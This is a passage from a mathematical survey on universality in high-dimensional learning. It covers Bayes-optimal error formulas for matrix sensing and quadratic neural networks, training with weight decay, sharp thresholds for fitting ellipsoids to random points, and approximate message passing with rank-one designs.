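The term ψ(r) is the free entropy of matrix denoising at strength r. If μ_t denotes the limiting eigenvalue distribution of S* + √t Z, with Z from the GOE, then

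ψ(r) = −½ ∬ log|x − y| μ_{1/r}(dx) μ_{1/r}(dy) − ¼ log r − 3/8.

Only eigenvalues appear, because the prior is silent about the eigenvectors.

The term Ψ_out(q) describes a one-dimensional problem, one copy per sample. Under the GOE, the projection Tr[GS*] is Gaussian with variance close to 2ρ. It is the sum of a part √(2q) V that the observer knows and a part √(2(ρ − q)) U that the observer does not, where U and V are independent standard Gaussians. Ψ_out(q) is the average log-likelihood of the label given V. When the overlap q is larger, the observer knows more of the projection before seeing the label.

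The last term couples the two problems through q and r. Its constant ¼ cancels ψ(0) = −¼, so the denoising part contributes nothing at r = 0.

Xu and colleagues prove the formula for GOE matrices with a second interpolation, which gradually scales the sensing matrices down to zero. Meanwhile, the observer receives a direct observation √r S* + Z of the signal, with r increasing, and Gaussian variables like U and V replace the projections. At the end, the matrix problem and the n scalar problems no longer interact, so their free entropies add. The speeds of the two changes can be chosen freely, and setting them according to the current average overlap controls the derivative of the free entropy along the path.

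Setting both derivatives of f to zero gives

q = ρ + 4ψ′(r),  r = 4α Ψ_out′(q).

By their Theorem 2.5, the maximiser q* is the limiting absolute overlap, which determines the optimal error.

These equations simplify for a linear channel with Gaussian noise of variance Δ. Let e = ρ − q be the error per dimension. Then Ψ_out(q) equals −½ log(Δ + 2e) up to a constant, so Ψ_out′(q) = 1/(Δ + 2e). Writing v = 1/r gives

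e = F(v),  v = (Δ + 2e)/(4α),

where F(v) is the smallest error with which one can estimate S* from S* + √v Z. Sensing with αd² measurements is therefore as hard as denoising the whole matrix at noise level v. Each label carries its own noise Δ and a further variance 2e from the part of the signal that the observer has not resolved, and more samples reduce both. Maillard and colleagues quote the denoising error in closed form:

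F(v) = v − (4π²/3) v² ∫ μ_v(x)³ dx.

### A signal from the GOE

The GOE itself is the simplest prior to work out by hand. The corresponding network has d neurons and output weights of both signs, because S* has positive and negative eigenvalues. Its energy is ρ = 1.

Adding √v Z to a GOE matrix gives a GOE matrix scaled by √(1 + v), so μ_v is a semicircle of variance 1 + v. The integral of its cubed density is 3/(4π²(1 + v)), and hence

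F(v) = v − v²/(1 + v) = v/(1 + v).

This is the familiar error for estimating one Gaussian number of variance 1 through Gaussian noise of variance v. Substituting v = (Δ + 2e)/(4α) gives a quadratic equation,

2e² + (4α + Δ − 2) e − Δ = 0.

The roots of the quadratic equation for e have product −Δ/2, so exactly one is positive, and the theorem applies at every α. For Δ = 1 and α = 1/2 the equation is 2e² + e − 1 = 0, and e = 1/2. This satisfies the original pair of equations, since v = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Theorem 2.5 gives an absolute overlap of 1/2 and an error of ρ² − q*² = 3/4 on S* ⊗ S*. A linear channel reveals the sign of the signal, so the error on S* itself is 1/2.

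| α = n/d² | e at Δ = 1 | e at Δ = 0.1 | e as Δ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0 |

As Δ tends to 0, the positive root tends to 1 − 2α for α ≤ 1/2 and to 0 for α > 1/2. The threshold α = 1/2 corresponds to d²/2 samples, the number of free parameters of a symmetric matrix.

In the noiseless limit, the error is the same for any n linearly independent measurements, so no universality theorem is needed. The flattened signal has p = d(d+1)/2 independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, and the measurements determine its component in an n-dimensional subspace, which leaves a fraction 1 − n/p of the energy undetermined. With noise, the posterior mean is a ridge regression estimate, and its error depends on the eigenvalues of the n×n matrix with entries Tr[Φ_μ Φ_ν]. Universality here means that these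 eigenvalues have the same limiting distribution for rank-one and GOE matrices. For other priors the posterior is not Gaussian, and the eigenvalues alone do not determine the error.

### Narrow teachers and perfect recovery

The teacher network has a Wishart signal with ρ = 1 + 1/κ. Without data, the best estimate of S* is its mean, the identity matrix, with error 1/κ. By Theorem 2.10 of Xu and colleagues, the student's rescaled test error converges to κ(ρ − q*), which equals 1 at α = 0. The rescaling is natural because an error e in the estimate of S* gives a fresh projection Tr[ΦS*] an error variance of 2e.

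This theorem needs one more interpolation than the sensing theorems, because the network's own noise is only approximately Gaussian and independent of the input. Xu and colleagues gradually replace that noise with Gaussian noise. To keep the Gaussian part away from zero at the start of the path, they also add Gaussian noise to the output, with variance Δ_0 > 0 after the rescaling by √d. The effective noise becomes Δ = 2a(2 + a)/κ + Δ_0. They believe that the added noise is unnecessary.

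The formula also shows how many samples a student needs for perfect recovery as the noise vanishes. For κ < 1, S* has (1 − κ)d zero eigenvalues. Adding √v Z with small v spreads them into a narrow semicircle of variance (1 − κ)v, which contributes 3(1 − κ)²/(4π²v) to the integral of μ_v³. The other eigenvalues contribute a bounded amount. Therefore, for small v,

F(v) ≈ v − (1 − κ)² v = (2κ − κ²) v.

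Without noise, v = e/(2α), and a small error e must satisfy e ≈ (2κ − κ²) e/(2α). The two sides are equal at α = κ − κ²/2, where Maillard and colleagues find that the error reaches zero. For κ ≥ 1 the threshold is 1/2.

Counting parameters gives the same number. There are md weights, and the rotations O that leave S* unchanged remove m(m − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. With d = 100 and m = 50, this leaves 3,775 free parameters, compared with 5,050 for an unrestricted symmetric matrix.

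For wide teachers (large κ), √κ (S* − I) is close to a GOE matrix, and the noiseless error is again 1 − 2α. For narrow teachers (small κ) with α = α̃κ, the noiseless error is 1 when α̃ ≤ 1/2 and 4α̃(1 − α̃) when 1/2 ≤ α̃ ≤ 1. With a narrow teacher, the student therefore learns nothing beyond the mean until there are half as many samples as weights.

Maillard and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on the actual rank-one data, with d up to 200 and κ = 1/2. Without label noise, the test error was close to twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions over 64 random initialisations brought it close to the optimum. A random draw from the posterior has exactly twice the error of the posterior mean, so they conjectured that gradient descent from a random start samples the posterior. With label noise, gradient descent no longer matched posterior sampling, and even the averaged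 prediction was worse than optimal.

### Sequences of tokens

The theorems of Xu and colleagues have a rectangular version, with an application to sequences. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) introduced a simple model of learning from sequences of tokens, the vectors that language models process. An input is a d×L matrix X whose L columns are tokens of dimension d, and the label depends on it through

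(1/(k (dL)^{1/4})) Σ X_ia U_iγ V_γa,

where U is d×k, V is k×L, and both have independent Gaussian entries. This is matrix sensing with signal S* = UV/k. One set of weights acts on the token coordinates and the other on the positions in the sequence. A rank-k signal has k(d + L − k) free parameters, whereas a student who flattens X into one long vector and runs linear regression has to fit dL coefficients. The original paper computed the Bayes-optimal error and the improvement over such a regression by non-rigorous methods.

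Xu and colleagues prove that the predicted error is correct when n = αdL and k is proportional to d. For a linear channel with Gaussian noise, the effective noise level becomes v = (Δ + e)/α, and F(v) is the error of denoising a rectangular matrix. The factors 4 and 2 disappear because the entries of S* no longer come in equal pairs. The inputs in the original model are already Gaussian, and universality extends the same limit to sensing matrices whose entries are independent and non-Gaussian, with enough finite moments.

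### Convex recovery and the number 3

A practitioner rarely knows the prior and may prefer to minimise a convex penalty among all matrices that fit the data. Abbasi, Salehi and Hassibi (2019) proved in *Universality in Learning from Linear Measurements* that, without noise, this convex program recovers the signal with probability tending to one if and only if it does so for Gaussian measurement vectors with the same mean and covariance. The measurement vectors need an invertible covariance, subexponential tails, a mean that is small compared with their typical length, and a squared length with small relative fluctuations. The penalty must be a sum of convex functions of the individual coordinates, each three times differentiable except at finitely many points.

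The trace is such a penalty, and on positive semidefinite matrices it equals the nuclear norm, the usual convex substitute for the rank. Abbasi and colleagues deduce that 3dk measurements of the form aᵀS*a suffice to recover a positive semidefinite matrix S* of fixed rank k. The case k = 1 is phase retrieval by the PhaseLift algorithm, with a threshold of 3d.

They state this corollary for every vector a with independent subgaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1, which is too broad. If the entries are random signs, then a_1² = a_2² = 1, so a signal with a single 1 in the first diagonal position always gives the same measurements as one with the 1 in the second. The flattened a aᵀ then has constant diagonal entries and a singular covariance, so the theorem does not apply.

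For Gaussian a, the constant 3 should also be treated with some caution. The optimality conditions of the program involve weighted sums of the matrices a_i a_iᵀ. With only about 3d terms, such a sum can have quite different eigenvalues from a sum of GOE matrices, and a fixed-rank signal with energy of order d is itself a spectral spike. In simulations with d = 40, Abbasi and colleagues found similar transitions for the two designs, but the error became extremely small well before 3dk measurements.

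### Training with weight decay

The regime n = αd² is better suited to universality, and there the nuclear norm arises from ordinary training. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani et al., 2025) studies a student network that minimises squared error plus weight decay, λ Σ ‖w_k‖². With S = WWᵀ/√(md), the weight decay equals λ√(md) Tr S. If the student has at least d neurons, S can be any positive semidefinite matrix, so training is equivalent to a convex problem in S with a nuclear-norm penalty. The loss is not convex in W, but at this width every local minimum is global, so gradient descent that converges to a minimum reaches a global one.

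Their Theorem 1 gives the limiting test error, which has the same structure as the optimal one:

e = lim (1/d) E‖η(S* + √v Z) − S*‖²,  v = (Δ + 2e)/(4α).

The function η subtracts a constant from every eigenvalue and replaces negative results with zero, and a second equation determines the constant from λ. This shrinks the eigenvalues and sets small ones to zero, as the Lasso does with coefficients. The optimal F(v) uses the best possible estimate of S* instead of η, so weight decay can at most match it. The limit is the same for any student width of at least d, provided λ is scaled to match.

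For a noiseless teacher with κ = 0.2, the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Event | n/d² | Samples at d = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal student recovers S* | 0.18 | 16,200 |
| Training with vanishing weight decay recovers S* | 0.256 | 23,000 |
| Only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the data | 0.34 | 30,600 |
| Samples match the entries of a symmetric matrix | 0.50 | 45,000 |

Between the second and third rows, many networks fit the data exactly, and weight decay selects the correct one. In simulations at d = 300 with this teacher, the test error of gradient descent followed the theoretical curve closely.

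For narrow teachers, training with weight decay needs three times as many samples as the optimal student. The constant that η subtracts has to exceed the edge 2√v of the noise eigenvalues, or noise would enter the estimate. This shift adds a squared error of 4v to each of the κd signal eigenvalues, on top of the 2v that the optimal student also has. The ratio is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. This matches the constant of Abbasi and colleagues, but here the rank grows with d and the signal has a bounded spectrum.

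The universality step in this theorem is less complete than the one for the Bayes-optimal error. Erba and colleagues justify replacing the rank-one matrices with GOE matrices by citing the earlier interpolation proofs and sketching how to adapt them. Bandeira and Maillard's result for minimum values does not apply directly, because the squared loss is unbounded and training does not confine S to a fixed operator-norm ball. A full proof would have to show that the minimiser's eigenvalues stay bounded and that large residuals do not invalidate the replacement.

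Two papers go beyond this setting. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies students of limited width, whose S has limited rank, and finds that at the best width their error decays at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal student's. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the whole course of training for Gaussian sensing matrices. Its extension to rank-one designs is a conjecture, supported by a proof sketch and by simulations in which the loss and the error evolve similarly under both designs.

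### Other inputs and other activations

The theorems of Xu and colleagues cover non-Gaussian inputs x only if the matrices Φ meet their assumption, and they leave a systematic study of which designs do so to later work. When the entries of x are independent but non-Gaussian, the diagonal of Φ usually has a different variance from that of the GOE. This probably matters little for rotationally invariant signals. The diagonal holds only about 2/d of the energy of a GOE signal, so even if the entries of x are random signs, which give no information about the diagonal, only about 2% of the energy would be lost at d = 100. For a Wishart signal, the diagonal is close to that of the identity, which the student knows in advance. A proof would use a surrogate whose diagonal variance differs from the GOE's and show that the difference does not affect the limit.

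The problem is harder for other activations. Maillard and colleagues consider replacing the square with the p-th power for p ≥ 3, which makes the network linear in a tensor, the sum of the p-fold tensor products of its weight vectors. It is unknown whether a Gaussian surrogate exists for the corresponding designs, or how well one can denoise a tensor whose rank is proportional to d.

Physicists have nevertheless obtained approximate formulas for the Bayes-optimal error by heuristic methods. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) treats general activations with n of order d² and predicts a transition in what the student can learn. For a squared activation and Gaussian weights there is no transition, since the labels determine W only up to a rotation. There is one if the weights take discrete values, because rotating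 W generally makes them non-discrete. For activations with components of degree three or more, the paper predicts a transition even for Gaussian weights, because these components distinguish W from its rotations. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) computes error curves for ReLU and tanh, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the approach to multilayer networks.

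*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) notes that rigorous results for extensive-width networks are few and concern simpler settings. Its derivation assumes without proof that certain projections computed with one sample or weight left out are Gaussian.

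## Fitting an ellipsoid to random points

In noiseless matrix sensing, the equations for the unknown matrix always have a solution, the signal that produced the labels. Without a signal, rank-one equations may have no positive semidefinite solution. The ellipsoid fitting problem is to determine when they do have one, that is, when an ellipsoid centred at the origin passes through n independent standard Gaussian points x_1, …, x_n in d dimensions.

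A positive semidefinite matrix S describes the ellipsoid {x : xᵀSx = d}. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of S, and the axis for eigenvalue λ has half-length √(d/λ), so S = I gives the sphere of radius √d. (A zero eigenvalue gives an infinitely long axis, which the problem allows.) A fit is a solution of

x_μᵀ S x_μ = d for μ = 1, …, n, with S ⪰ 0.

The sphere nearly fits, because ‖x_μ‖² differs from d only by about √(2d). With n ≤ d points, an exact fit always exists, since a linear change of coordinates can send the points to √d times the coordinate vectors. With more than d(d+1)/2 points, no exact fit exists, because there are more equations than independent entries of S. Saunderson, Parrilo and Willsky came to the problem while splitting matrices into a diagonal and a low-rank part. They conjectured from simulations that the transition from fit to no fit is sharp and occurs at n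 = d²/4.

### Why a quarter of d²

In terms of the rank-one design Φ_μ = (x_μ x_μᵀ − I)/√d, the equations become

Tr[Φ_μ S] = (d − Tr S)/√d for every μ.

The right-hand side is the same for all μ. Conversely, if S ⪰ 0 is nonzero and Tr[Φ_μ S] is the same for all n points, then x_μᵀSx_μ is also the same for all of them. If the points span the space, rescaling S then gives a fit. The problem is therefore to find a nonzero positive semidefinite S that satisfies n − 1 homogeneous linear equations.

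If each Φ_μ is replaced with a GOE matrix, the solutions of the linear equations form a uniformly random subspace. Two subspaces in general position share a nonzero vector when the number of equations defining one is smaller than the dimension of the other. A result from convex geometry extends this rule, in the high-dimensional limit, to a random subspace and a convex cone, with the cone's statistical dimension in place of the dimension. The statistical dimension is the average of ‖Π(Z)‖², where Z is a standard Gaussian vector and Π(Z) is the closest point to Z in the cone.

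The closest positive semidefinite matrix to a symmetric matrix Z = Z₊ − Z₋ is its positive part Z₊, and ‖Z‖² = ‖Z₊‖² + ‖Z₋‖². Since Z and −Z have the same law, ‖Z₊‖² and ‖Z₋‖² have the same average, which is half of d(d+1)/2. The statistical dimension of the positive semidefinite cone is therefore d(d+1)/4, or 2,525 at d = 100. The positivity constraint halves the number of points that an ellipsoid can fit.

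The conjecture is therefore a universality statement about whether the equations have a solution. This universality is not obvious, because the solution space of the rank-one equations is not uniformly oriented.

### The approximate threshold

Bandeira and Maillard proved a version of the conjecture that tolerates small errors. Measure the misfit at point μ by

t_μ(S) = √d (x_μᵀSx_μ/d − 1).

For the sphere, t_μ is close to a Gaussian with variance 2, so the average of |t_μ| tends to 2/√π ≈ 1.13.

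- **Below the threshold.** Suppose limsup n/d² < 1/4 and 1 ≤ r < 4/3. There are constants 0 < λ₋ ≤ λ₊, depending only on this limsup, such that for every ε > 0, with probability tending to one, some S with all its eigenvalues in [λ₋, λ₊] satisfies (1/n) Σ |t_μ(S)|^r ≤ ε.
- **Above the threshold.** Suppose liminf n/d² > 1/4, and let φ be a non-decreasing differentiable function on [0, ∞) that vanishes only at 0. There is an ε > 0 such that for every M, with probability tending to one, no S with all its eigenvalues in [0, M] satisfies (1/n) Σ φ(|t_μ(S)|) ≤ ε.

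In units of √d, the shortest axis of the ellipsoid has half-length λ_max^(−1/2). The second theorem therefore rules out even an approximate fit by any ellipsoid whose shortest axis is bounded away from zero. The first theorem provides ellipsoids whose axes are all bounded above and away from zero.

The proofs of both theorems combine the interpolation argument for universality with an analysis of the GOE problem. For GOE matrices, the approximate and exact thresholds are both 1/4. Below this threshold, there are exact solutions with eigenvalues in a fixed interval. Above it, for any fixed b ≠ 0, every positive semidefinite S violates a fixed fraction of the equations Tr[G_μ S] = b by more than a fixed amount.

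The limit of 4/3 on r comes from the exponential tails of the rank-one projections. The proof needs the average of |Tr[Φ_μ R]|^r to stay bounded uniformly over all R of operator norm 1, and a grid over these matrices has about e^{Cd²} points. For a fixed R, a single term reaches size n with probability about exp(−c d^{1/2+2/r}). This is small enough for a union bound over the grid when 1/2 + 2/r ≥ 2, or r ≤ 4/3. The proof uses a power slightly above r, so it needs r < 4/3. Bandeira and Maillard think that a finer analysis might extend the range towards 2.

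### What a small average error leaves open

The first theorem keeps ε fixed as d tends to infinity, and ε can shrink only after that limit is taken. An exact fit needs ε = 0 at each finite d. Universality of the minimum error does not establish an exact fit, because it determines that error only up to a difference that vanishes in the limit.

Koehler and Sohn (2026), in *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting*, give an example in which such a difference is decisive. Let Φ equal I/d or −I/d with probability 1/(2d) each, and call these samples exceptional. Otherwise let Φ be Gaussian, with a covariance chosen so that Φ as a whole has the same covariance as the GOE. For every S with trace d, Tr[ΦS] is 1 or −1 on the exceptional samples. Among 2,000 samples at d = 100, about 20 are exceptional, almost certainly with both signs present, so the values Tr[Φ_μ S] cannot all be equal.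 But the exceptional samples add only about 1/d to the average squared error. When n/d² has a limit below 1/4, the smallest average error therefore tends to zero, as it does for the GOE, but an exact solution almost never exists.

Above the threshold, the difficulty is that the spectrum of a fit may be unbounded. The matrix of an ellipsoid with a very short axis has a large eigenvalue, so the CLT condition may fail and the comparison with the GOE does not cover it. Bandeira and Maillard give two ways to finish the proof. The first is to show that, above 1/4, all fits have bounded operator norm with high probability. The second is to show that whenever a fit exists, one with bounded operator norm also exists. In the second approach, the bounded fit can be approximate, provided its error is below the ε of their theorem.

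### Exact fits before 2026

Until August 2026, the only proven upper bound on the number of random points an ellipsoid can fit exactly was d(d+1)/2, which comes from counting equations. Saunderson and colleagues proved that fits exist up to about d^{6/5} points, and *Near-optimal fitting of ellipsoids to random points* (Potechin, Turner and colleagues, 2022) later raised this lower bound to d² divided by a power of log d.

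Three independent papers in 2023 then removed the logarithms and proved that a fit exists for n ≤ d²/C, where C is a constant: *Ellipsoid Fitting up to a Constant* by Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, *Ellipsoid fitting up to constant via empirical covariance estimation* by Tulsiani and Wu, and a paper by Bandeira, Maillard, Mendelson and Paquette. None came close to C = 4. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the method of Hsieh and colleagues would give C = 1,000.

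These proofs write down one particular solution of the linear equations, such as the one closest to the identity, and show that it is positive semidefinite. Better estimates could not have closed the gap, because Bandeira, Lu and Nizić-Nikolac (2026) proved in *The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions* that such least-squares solutions stop being positive semidefinite at about d²/10 points.

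We can similarly prove that no fit exists by finding numbers y_μ that add up to zero and make the matrix Σ y_μ x_μ x_μᵀ positive definite. If S were a fit, then Tr[S Σ y_μ x_μ x_μᵀ] would equal d Σ y_μ = 0, but it must be positive for any nonzero S ⪰ 0. The least-squares choice of the y_μ works only when the number of points exceeds about 0.4d², so least squares alone leaves the range between 0.1d² and 0.4d² undecided.

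### Proofs of the exact threshold

Three groups independently proved the full conjecture in August 2026. With probability tending to one, some ellipsoid fits the points exactly if limsup n/d² < 1/4, and no ellipsoid, whatever its spectrum, does if liminf n/d² > 1/4.

Koehler and Sohn get below the threshold by repairing an approximate fit. They start from a matrix R̂ with eigenvalues between two positive constants, a vanishing average squared error and no single error above (log d)². They then look for a correction Δ that solves the linear equations exactly. If y is the vector of errors to remove, there is such a Δ with

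‖Δ‖_op ≤ C (‖y‖/d + (log d)⁴ max_μ |y_μ| / √d).

Both terms vanish, so R̂ + Δ is still positive definite, and it fits every point after rescaling. The bound has to hold for all y at once, because y depends on the same points as the equations. It also requires that no combination of the x_μ x_μᵀ be unusually small. This property fails in the example with exceptional samples.

Misiakiewicz and Wen (2026), in *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting*, avoid approximate fits. As S ranges over matrices with eigenvalues in a fixed interval, rescaled to have Frobenius norm of order one, the vectors (Tr[Φ_1 S], …, Tr[Φ_n S]) form a convex set. If this set does not contain the origin, a hyperplane separates it from the origin. The set therefore contains the origin if, for every unit vector y, some S in the range makes Σ y_μ Tr[Φ_μ S] positive. Under the GOE with n < d²/4,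 the largest value of √d times this sum is at least a constant times d, for all y simultaneously. For large d, a comparison error of smaller order than d cannot change the sign of this maximum, so an asymptotic universality theorem is enough to prove that an exact solution exists.

The comparison fails if y puts most of its weight on a few samples, since the sum is then far from a GOE matrix. Misiakiewicz and Wen set aside up to about d log d of the largest coordinates of y and impose the corresponding equations on S exactly. This has little effect because there are about d² equations in total. For the remaining coordinates they use Lindeberg's exchange argument, with an error governed by Σ |y_μ|³.

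Above the threshold, the proof instead splits the candidate S, scaled so that Tr[S²] = 1, into two parts. The head is the part with eigenvalues above d^{−1/4}. Since the squared eigenvalues add up to 1, the head has rank at most √d, which is 100 at d = 10,000. The rest has small eigenvalues, and its projections are nearly Gaussian. The proof keeps the true contribution of the head and replaces only the rest with its GOE counterpart. A grid over all heads needs e^{O(d^{3/2})} points, and the probability of failure at each is at most e^{−cd²}, so a union bound covers them all. This differs from both routes that Bandeira and Maillard named because it does not show that fits must have bounded spectra.

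Koehler and Sohn work with squared error, so they need no split above the threshold. With this loss, the leading part of the change at each step of Lindeberg's exchange depends only on the first two moments, which agree for the two designs. The result holds over all positive semidefinite S with trace d, including those with spectral spikes, for which the one-dimensional CLT condition fails. They add a small penalty that grows without bound near the boundary of the cone, which keeps the minimiser from jumping when one sample changes.

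This argument also gives the limit of the smallest average squared error. For Gaussian points it is about 0.002 at n = 0.26d², 0.04 at 0.3d² and 0.41 at 0.5d², compared with 2 for the sphere. The error grows only quadratically beyond the threshold, so just above the threshold an ellipsoid can nearly fit the points even though no exact fit exists.

De la Cerda and colleagues construct their solutions explicitly. Below the threshold, they start from the least-squares candidate and apply a function to the eigenvalues of its correction term, setting about half of them to zero. The resulting matrix is positive semidefinite but no longer satisfies the equations, so they adjust the correction term and repeat until the remaining errors are negligible. A similar iteration produces the numbers y_μ that rule out a fit above the threshold. They locate the transition within a relative window of 1/poly(log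 log d), which shrinks very slowly as d grows.

### Points with other distributions

If the coordinates are random signs, every point has squared length exactly d, so a sphere passes through any number of them. The threshold must therefore depend on the distribution of the points. Koehler and Sohn show that, for independent subgaussian coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a common fourth moment κ > 1, the threshold depends only on κ. The matching Gaussian design is the GOE with its diagonal variance changed to (κ − 1)/d. The diagonal matters because Tr S is of order d, so the diagonal of S contributes a non-vanishing fraction of Tr[S²].

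Let X follow the semicircle law on [−√2, √2], and write m(ω) and s(ω) for the averages of (X − ω)₊ and (X − ω)₊², where the subscript replaces negative values with zero. The threshold is

α*(κ) = s(ω) + ((κ − 3)/2) m(ω)²,  where ω solves ω = ((κ − 3)/2) m(ω).

At κ = 3 this gives ω = 0 and α* = s(0) = 1/4, half the variance of X. Solving the equations for other values of κ gives the following.

| Law of the coordinates | κ | Threshold n/d² | Points at d = 100 |
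|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−√3, √3] | 1.8 | 0.33 | 3,300 |
| Standard Gaussian | 3 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| 0 with probability 8/9, ±3 with probability 1/18 each | 9 | 0.13 | 1,300 |

A larger fourth moment makes the lengths of the points vary more, and this makes them harder to fit.

The limit of the squared error extends to some designs with weakly dependent coordinates, but exact fitting is more sensitive to the distribution of the points. Suppose a fixed fraction of the points lies on one line through the origin, spread continuously along it, and the rest are Gaussian. After rescaling, the points have identity covariance and subgaussian projections, but no ellipsoid fits once three of them fall on the line, because an ellipsoid meets a line in at most two places.

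## Message passing with rank-one designs

For matrix sensing with n of order d², the main candidate for reaching the optimal error in reasonable time is approximate message passing (AMP). Maillard and colleagues designed a version for rank-one designs and predicted its error by treating the sensing matrices as GOE matrices. They conjectured that this replacement is valid, and Nguyen and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in October 2026.

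### One iteration, step by step

Take the linear channel y_μ = Tr[Φ_μ S*] + √Δ ε_μ. The algorithm keeps an estimate Ŝ_t of the signal and one residual r_{t,μ} per measurement. Each iteration has three lines:

r_{t,μ} = y_μ − Tr[Φ_μ Ŝ_t] + b_t r_{t−1,μ}

R_t = Ŝ_t + (d/(2n)) Σ_μ r_{t,μ} Φ_μ

Ŝ_{t+1} = σ_t(R_t)

The residual is the part of the label that the current estimate doesn't explain, plus a memory term, or Onsager correction, equal to b_t times the previous residual. The second line, the back-projection, adds up the sensing matrices weighted by their residuals. The third line applies a scalar function σ_t, called a spectral denoiser, to the eigenvalues of R_t and keeps the eigenvectors. Knowledge about the signal enters through σ_t. For example, if the signal is positive semidefinite, σ_t can set negative eigenvalues to zero.

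Starting from Ŝ_0 = 0, the first back-projection is R_0 = (d/(2n)) Σ y_μ Φ_μ. The GOE covariance gives E[Tr[ΦS*] Φ] = (2/d) S*, so the average of R_0 is exactly S*. Each off-diagonal entry of R_0 also fluctuates, with variance close to

(d/(2n))² · n · (Δ + 2ρ) · (1/d) = (Δ + 2ρ)/(4αd),

where ρ is the signal energy and α = n/d². The matrix R_0 therefore looks like S* + √v Z, with Z from the GOE and v = (Δ + 2ρ)/(4α).

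In the next iteration the algorithm multiplies by the same Φ_μ again, although Ŝ_1 already depends on them. Sample μ entered R_0 through the term (d/(2n)) r_{0,μ} Φ_μ. Let L be the derivative of the denoiser at R_0, a linear map on symmetric matrices. Sample μ then shifts its own prediction Tr[Φ_μ Ŝ_1] by about

(d/(2n)) r_{0,μ} Tr[Φ_μ L(Φ_μ)] ≈ (tr L/n) r_{0,μ},

because the average of Tr[ΦL(Φ)] is (2/d) tr L. Adding b_1 r_{0,μ} with b_1 = tr L/n cancels the shift. In terms of the eigenvalues λ_j of R_0,

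tr L = Σ_{j≤k} (σ_0(λ_j) − σ_0(λ_k))/(λ_j − λ_k),

with σ_0′(λ_j) in place of the ratio when j = k. For a denoiser that multiplies every eigenvalue by s, this is sp, where p = d(d+1)/2, and so b_1 = sp/n.

The cancellation uses only the covariance of Φ, but it also requires Tr[ΦL(Φ)] to stay close to its average. This trace fluctuates much more for a rank-one design than for the GOE. When L is the identity, it equals Tr[Φ²], and at d = 100 its relative standard deviation is about 0.28 for the rank-one design and 0.02 for the GOE.

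### State evolution

With the memory correction in place, every iteration under a GOE design behaves like the first one. The denoiser receives S* + √v_t Z, and two numbers describe the progress of the algorithm:

v_t = (Δ + 2e_t)/(4α),

e_{t+1} = lim (1/d) E‖σ_t(S* + √v_t Z) − S*‖².

Here e_t is the error per dimension of Ŝ_t. Berthier, Montanari and Nguyen proved this recursion, called state evolution, for Gaussian designs and a broad class of updates that act on all coordinates jointly, including spectral denoisers. The full version also tracks the correlation between the noise matrices Z of different iterations.

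If σ_t is the best possible denoiser at noise level v_t, the second line becomes e_{t+1} = F(v_t), where F is the denoising error that appeared in the formula for the Bayes-optimal error. A fixed point of the recursion therefore solves the same two equations as the optimal error. Maillard and colleagues use the optimal denoiser in explicit form,

σ(λ) = λ − 2v · PV∫ ρ_v(t)/(λ − t) dt,

where ρ_v is the limiting eigenvalue density of S* + √v Z and PV denotes the principal value. Noise spreads the eigenvalues apart, and the integral estimates how far each one has moved.

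For a GOE signal, the formula reduces to σ(λ) = λ/(1 + v). With Δ = 1 and α = 1/2, the recursion is as follows.

| Iteration t | Error e_t | Noise level v_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 1.024 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 1.006 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 1.001 |

The optimal error is 0.5, and near this value each iteration divides the remaining gap by about 4.

When the fixed-point equations have several solutions, an algorithm that starts without information about the signal can converge to one with a larger than optimal error. This happens in phase retrieval with a Gaussian signal vector, where perfect recovery is possible from d measurements but AMP needs about 1.13d. For the quadratic teacher network, Maillard and colleagues found a single fixed point for all the parameters they examined. They ran the algorithm on rank-one data with d = 100 and d = 200, at width d/2,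 with and without label noise. Its errors, averaged over 8 runs, agreed closely with the optimal curve.

### Equal free entropies, different iterates

The MMSE theorem of Xu and colleagues does not explain this agreement because it does not compare iterates. A central limit theorem for the first back-projection is not enough either. Dwivedi and Kim point out that later updates reuse the matrix and depend on earlier iterates, so the terms in the sums are no longer independent.

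Lovig, Wang and Fan (2025), in *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, give an example in which universality of the optimum does not carry over to an algorithm. The signal θ* is the vector of n ones, and the observations are y = Wθ* without noise, where W is an n×n matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance 1/n. The update applies a scalar function g to every coordinate and then multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix whose first row is (1, …, 1)/√n. It is Lipschitz, and state evolution correctly predicts its iterates when W is Gaussian.

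The problem first appears in the second iterate, whose first coordinate is a sum of n terms divided by √n. This coordinate is close to c√n, where c is the average of g(1 + ξ) for a standard Gaussian ξ. When the algorithm multiplies by W again, the coordinate contributes c√n W_{i1} to measurement i. If the entries of W are random signs divided by √n, this contribution is c or −c for every n. With g(x) = x, the coordinate accounts for half of the iterate's squared length. The optimal error is the same for all such designs, but the second iterate of this algorithm is one of the directions in which the one-dimensional CLT condition fails.

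### Earlier theorems for independent entries

A separable update, which applies a scalar function to each coordinate separately, avoids this problem because it gives no single coordinate a fixed share of the length. Most AMP universality theorems therefore began with separable updates and independent entries. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari treated polynomial functions and subgaussian matrices. Chen and Lam extended the result to Lipschitz functions in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2020), and Han later proved it for individual coordinates of the iterates. Dwivedi and Kim's fourth-moment theorem, also in this setting, allows entries with different laws but requires a common variance. They give an example in which the variances are right only on average and the usual state evolution fails.

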